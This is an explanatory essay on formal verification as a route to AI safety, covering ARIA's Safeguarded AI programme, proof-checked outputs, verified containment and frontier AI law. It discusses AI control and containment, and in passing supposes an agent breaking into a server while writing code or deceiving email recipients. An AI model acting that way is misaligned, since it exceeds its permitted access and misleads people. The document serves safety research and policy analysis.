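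Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proofs are the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence. They expect advanced AI to do much of the work by finding proofs and by helping researchers extract what a network has learned and put it in a form that is easier to verify. On this view, the effort that verification takes today is a poor guide to what it will take in the future.

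### Specifications, the physical world and scale

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the parts a guarantee needs. The most basic missing part is the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use "never cause a human to be harmed" as an example, and acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize. They suggest using several specifications at once, learning a range of possible ones, or defining harm separately for each context. This helps when the candidate specifications are wrong in different ways, but if they all omit the same kind of harm, the certificate won't cover it.

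A second objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that our models of most relevant parts of the physical world are too rough to support strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues would make the model conservative by including everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

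The drone calculation assumes that the network accelerates toward the fence as hard as it can. The same method works badly for a model that talks to people. If the world model allows for every possible reaction to a sentence, including one that leads to someone being hurt, no sentence can be proved safe. If it leaves out the unlikely reactions, the proof doesn't cover them.

The third problem is scale, since researchers have certified a 124-million-parameter language model only for small shifts in its inputs. To address this, Ammann proposes letting AI search for short certificates that are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance x from its target at every step. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the machine approaches the target from any starting point. For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn a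 suitable quantity to replace x².

A checker must still confirm that the learned quantity decreases in every state. This may be feasible for a small controller with a few measured inputs, but it doesn't help with a general-purpose model unless someone can state which quantity should decrease.

These replies are strongest where engineers already have equations and limits, and weakest for the open-ended uses that distinguish frontier models. For those uses, a lower compute penalty wouldn't remove the objections.

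### What happened to Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest practical test of these ideas described here. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, founded it to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the phase of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialized machine-learning systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations, and that many of the capabilities the programme needed would therefore probably arrive without its help. It had already seemed more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million into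 tools for modeling and proof.

It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains and turned to cybersecurity. The programme, which Ammann now directs, ends in late 2027. Its current projects include eight in cybersecurity, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

ARIA now wants AI to produce verified software and other artifacts, and has given up its earlier plan to demonstrate a safer way to deploy frontier AI. The change shows how quickly frontier progress can overtake a research plan. It doesn't show that guarantees for AI systems are impossible, since ARIA stopped the earlier work before anyone had tried it at the planned scale.

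### Proving the output instead of the network

A guarantee about a model's output doesn't require one about the model:

1. A person, perhaps with AI assistance, writes a formal specification for a program.
2. An unconstrained model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the checker rejects it, the model tries again.

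The model can have any architecture and even be untrustworthy, because the checker doesn't rely on the model's output being correct. A failed attempt wastes compute but doesn't produce a false certificate if the checker is sound.

People have verified software by hand for decades, but it takes a lot of labor. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year.

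AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. Current models would probably do better. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that in 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The rewrite comes with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data.

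A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that specification. The example shows why people have to review specifications carefully, even if they never read the proofs. The amount that a proof can establish also varies greatly by task:

| Output | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
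| Compression software | Decompression restores the file | Speed and file size, unless specified |
| Operating-system kernel | Programs can't read each other's data without permission | Hardware flaws and badly chosen permissions |
| Power-grid controller | The grid stays within limits in a mathematical model | Whether the real grid matches the model |
| Medical advice or a business plan | Little beyond individual calculations | Whether the advice is good or harmful |

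ARIA expects that proofs could eliminate whole classes of software flaws. It excludes attacks that rely on misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical measurements of the hardware or deceiving people, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of cyberattack costs. Even for these attacks, the proof may need to extend down to the hardware, because a compiler error can make correct source code vulnerable.

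A proof about a finished program also doesn't cover what an agent did while writing it. An agent with internet access could break into a server while producing correct code. Verified outputs therefore reduce the need to trust a model's work, but the agent still needs to be contained while it acts.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, three serious frontier AI bills were before the US Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

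| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

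"Verification" here means an outside audit. Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement for formal proofs in any of the three. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which called for model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports. The SAFE AI Act's safety standards could in principle require proofs, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, when efficiency would have grown nearly 15-fold by the delay formula. The White House has separately given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

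California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require proofs either. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar publication requirements in New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks.

These laws' definitions would not work as specifications either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws define catastrophic risk partly by deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident. A court can apply that definition after an incident, but a verifier would also need a model of how the system's words and actions lead to those outcomes.

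The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, including adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Its rules for high-risk applications require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A certified radius could serve as evidence of robustness, but the Act doesn't require one.

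The evidence developers currently provide is much weaker than a guarantee. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

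The review supports part of Dalrymple and colleagues' case, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model, but it doesn't show that developers could offer a proof instead. If a law required such a proof for general-purpose models today, no developer could comply, so the law would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks the risk justifies a ban can argue for it directly, but calling it a verification requirement would hide that nobody knows what evidence would lift it.

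### Rules that require less than a full guarantee

Governments could instead require guarantees where a specification exists and the guarantee would reduce capability only slightly. Containment is a good candidate. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel, completed the proof that the kernel isolates programs from one another on AArch64, a common processor architecture. A rule could require agents with access to dangerous equipment or sensitive networks to run behind this kind of isolation. The model would lose no accuracy, but developers would have to adapt their software, and some tasks would become slower or impossible without wider access.

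Such a rule would limit only the channels it covers. An agent permitted to send email can still deceive the recipient, and the proof assumes the hardware works correctly. The rule could apply alongside runtime limits on payments, file changes or physical movements, which are also simple enough to verify.

Another option is to regulate by use, as aviation does. Regulators could require a machine-checked proof of the most important properties of software that AI writes for power grids, medical devices or cryptography, but not for a program that sorts holiday photographs. The burden would fall only on the uses that need the assurance, and the same frontier model could write both kinds of program. Foreign and open models would also be less of a problem, because the operator of a power grid would have to meet the rule whichever model wrote the code.

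Use-based rules can't stop someone from deliberately using a model to cause harm, since an attacker won't submit malware for certification. Governments still need controls on the models themselves to guard against this, and for now those controls have to rely on tests, monitoring and restricted access.

Regulators could also require developers to disclose which of their safety claims they have proved, with the exact specification, the assumptions and a file that outsiders can check. This would have almost no effect on capability. It would also let regulators see whether the proof for a "certified" system covers its access to a network or only tiny changes to its inputs.

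Liability could encourage guarantees without requiring them. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer would then have a financial reason to install a verified barrier if it costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. This incentive is weaker for catastrophic harm, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that no one has yet turned the general principle of liability for severe harms into a workable standard.
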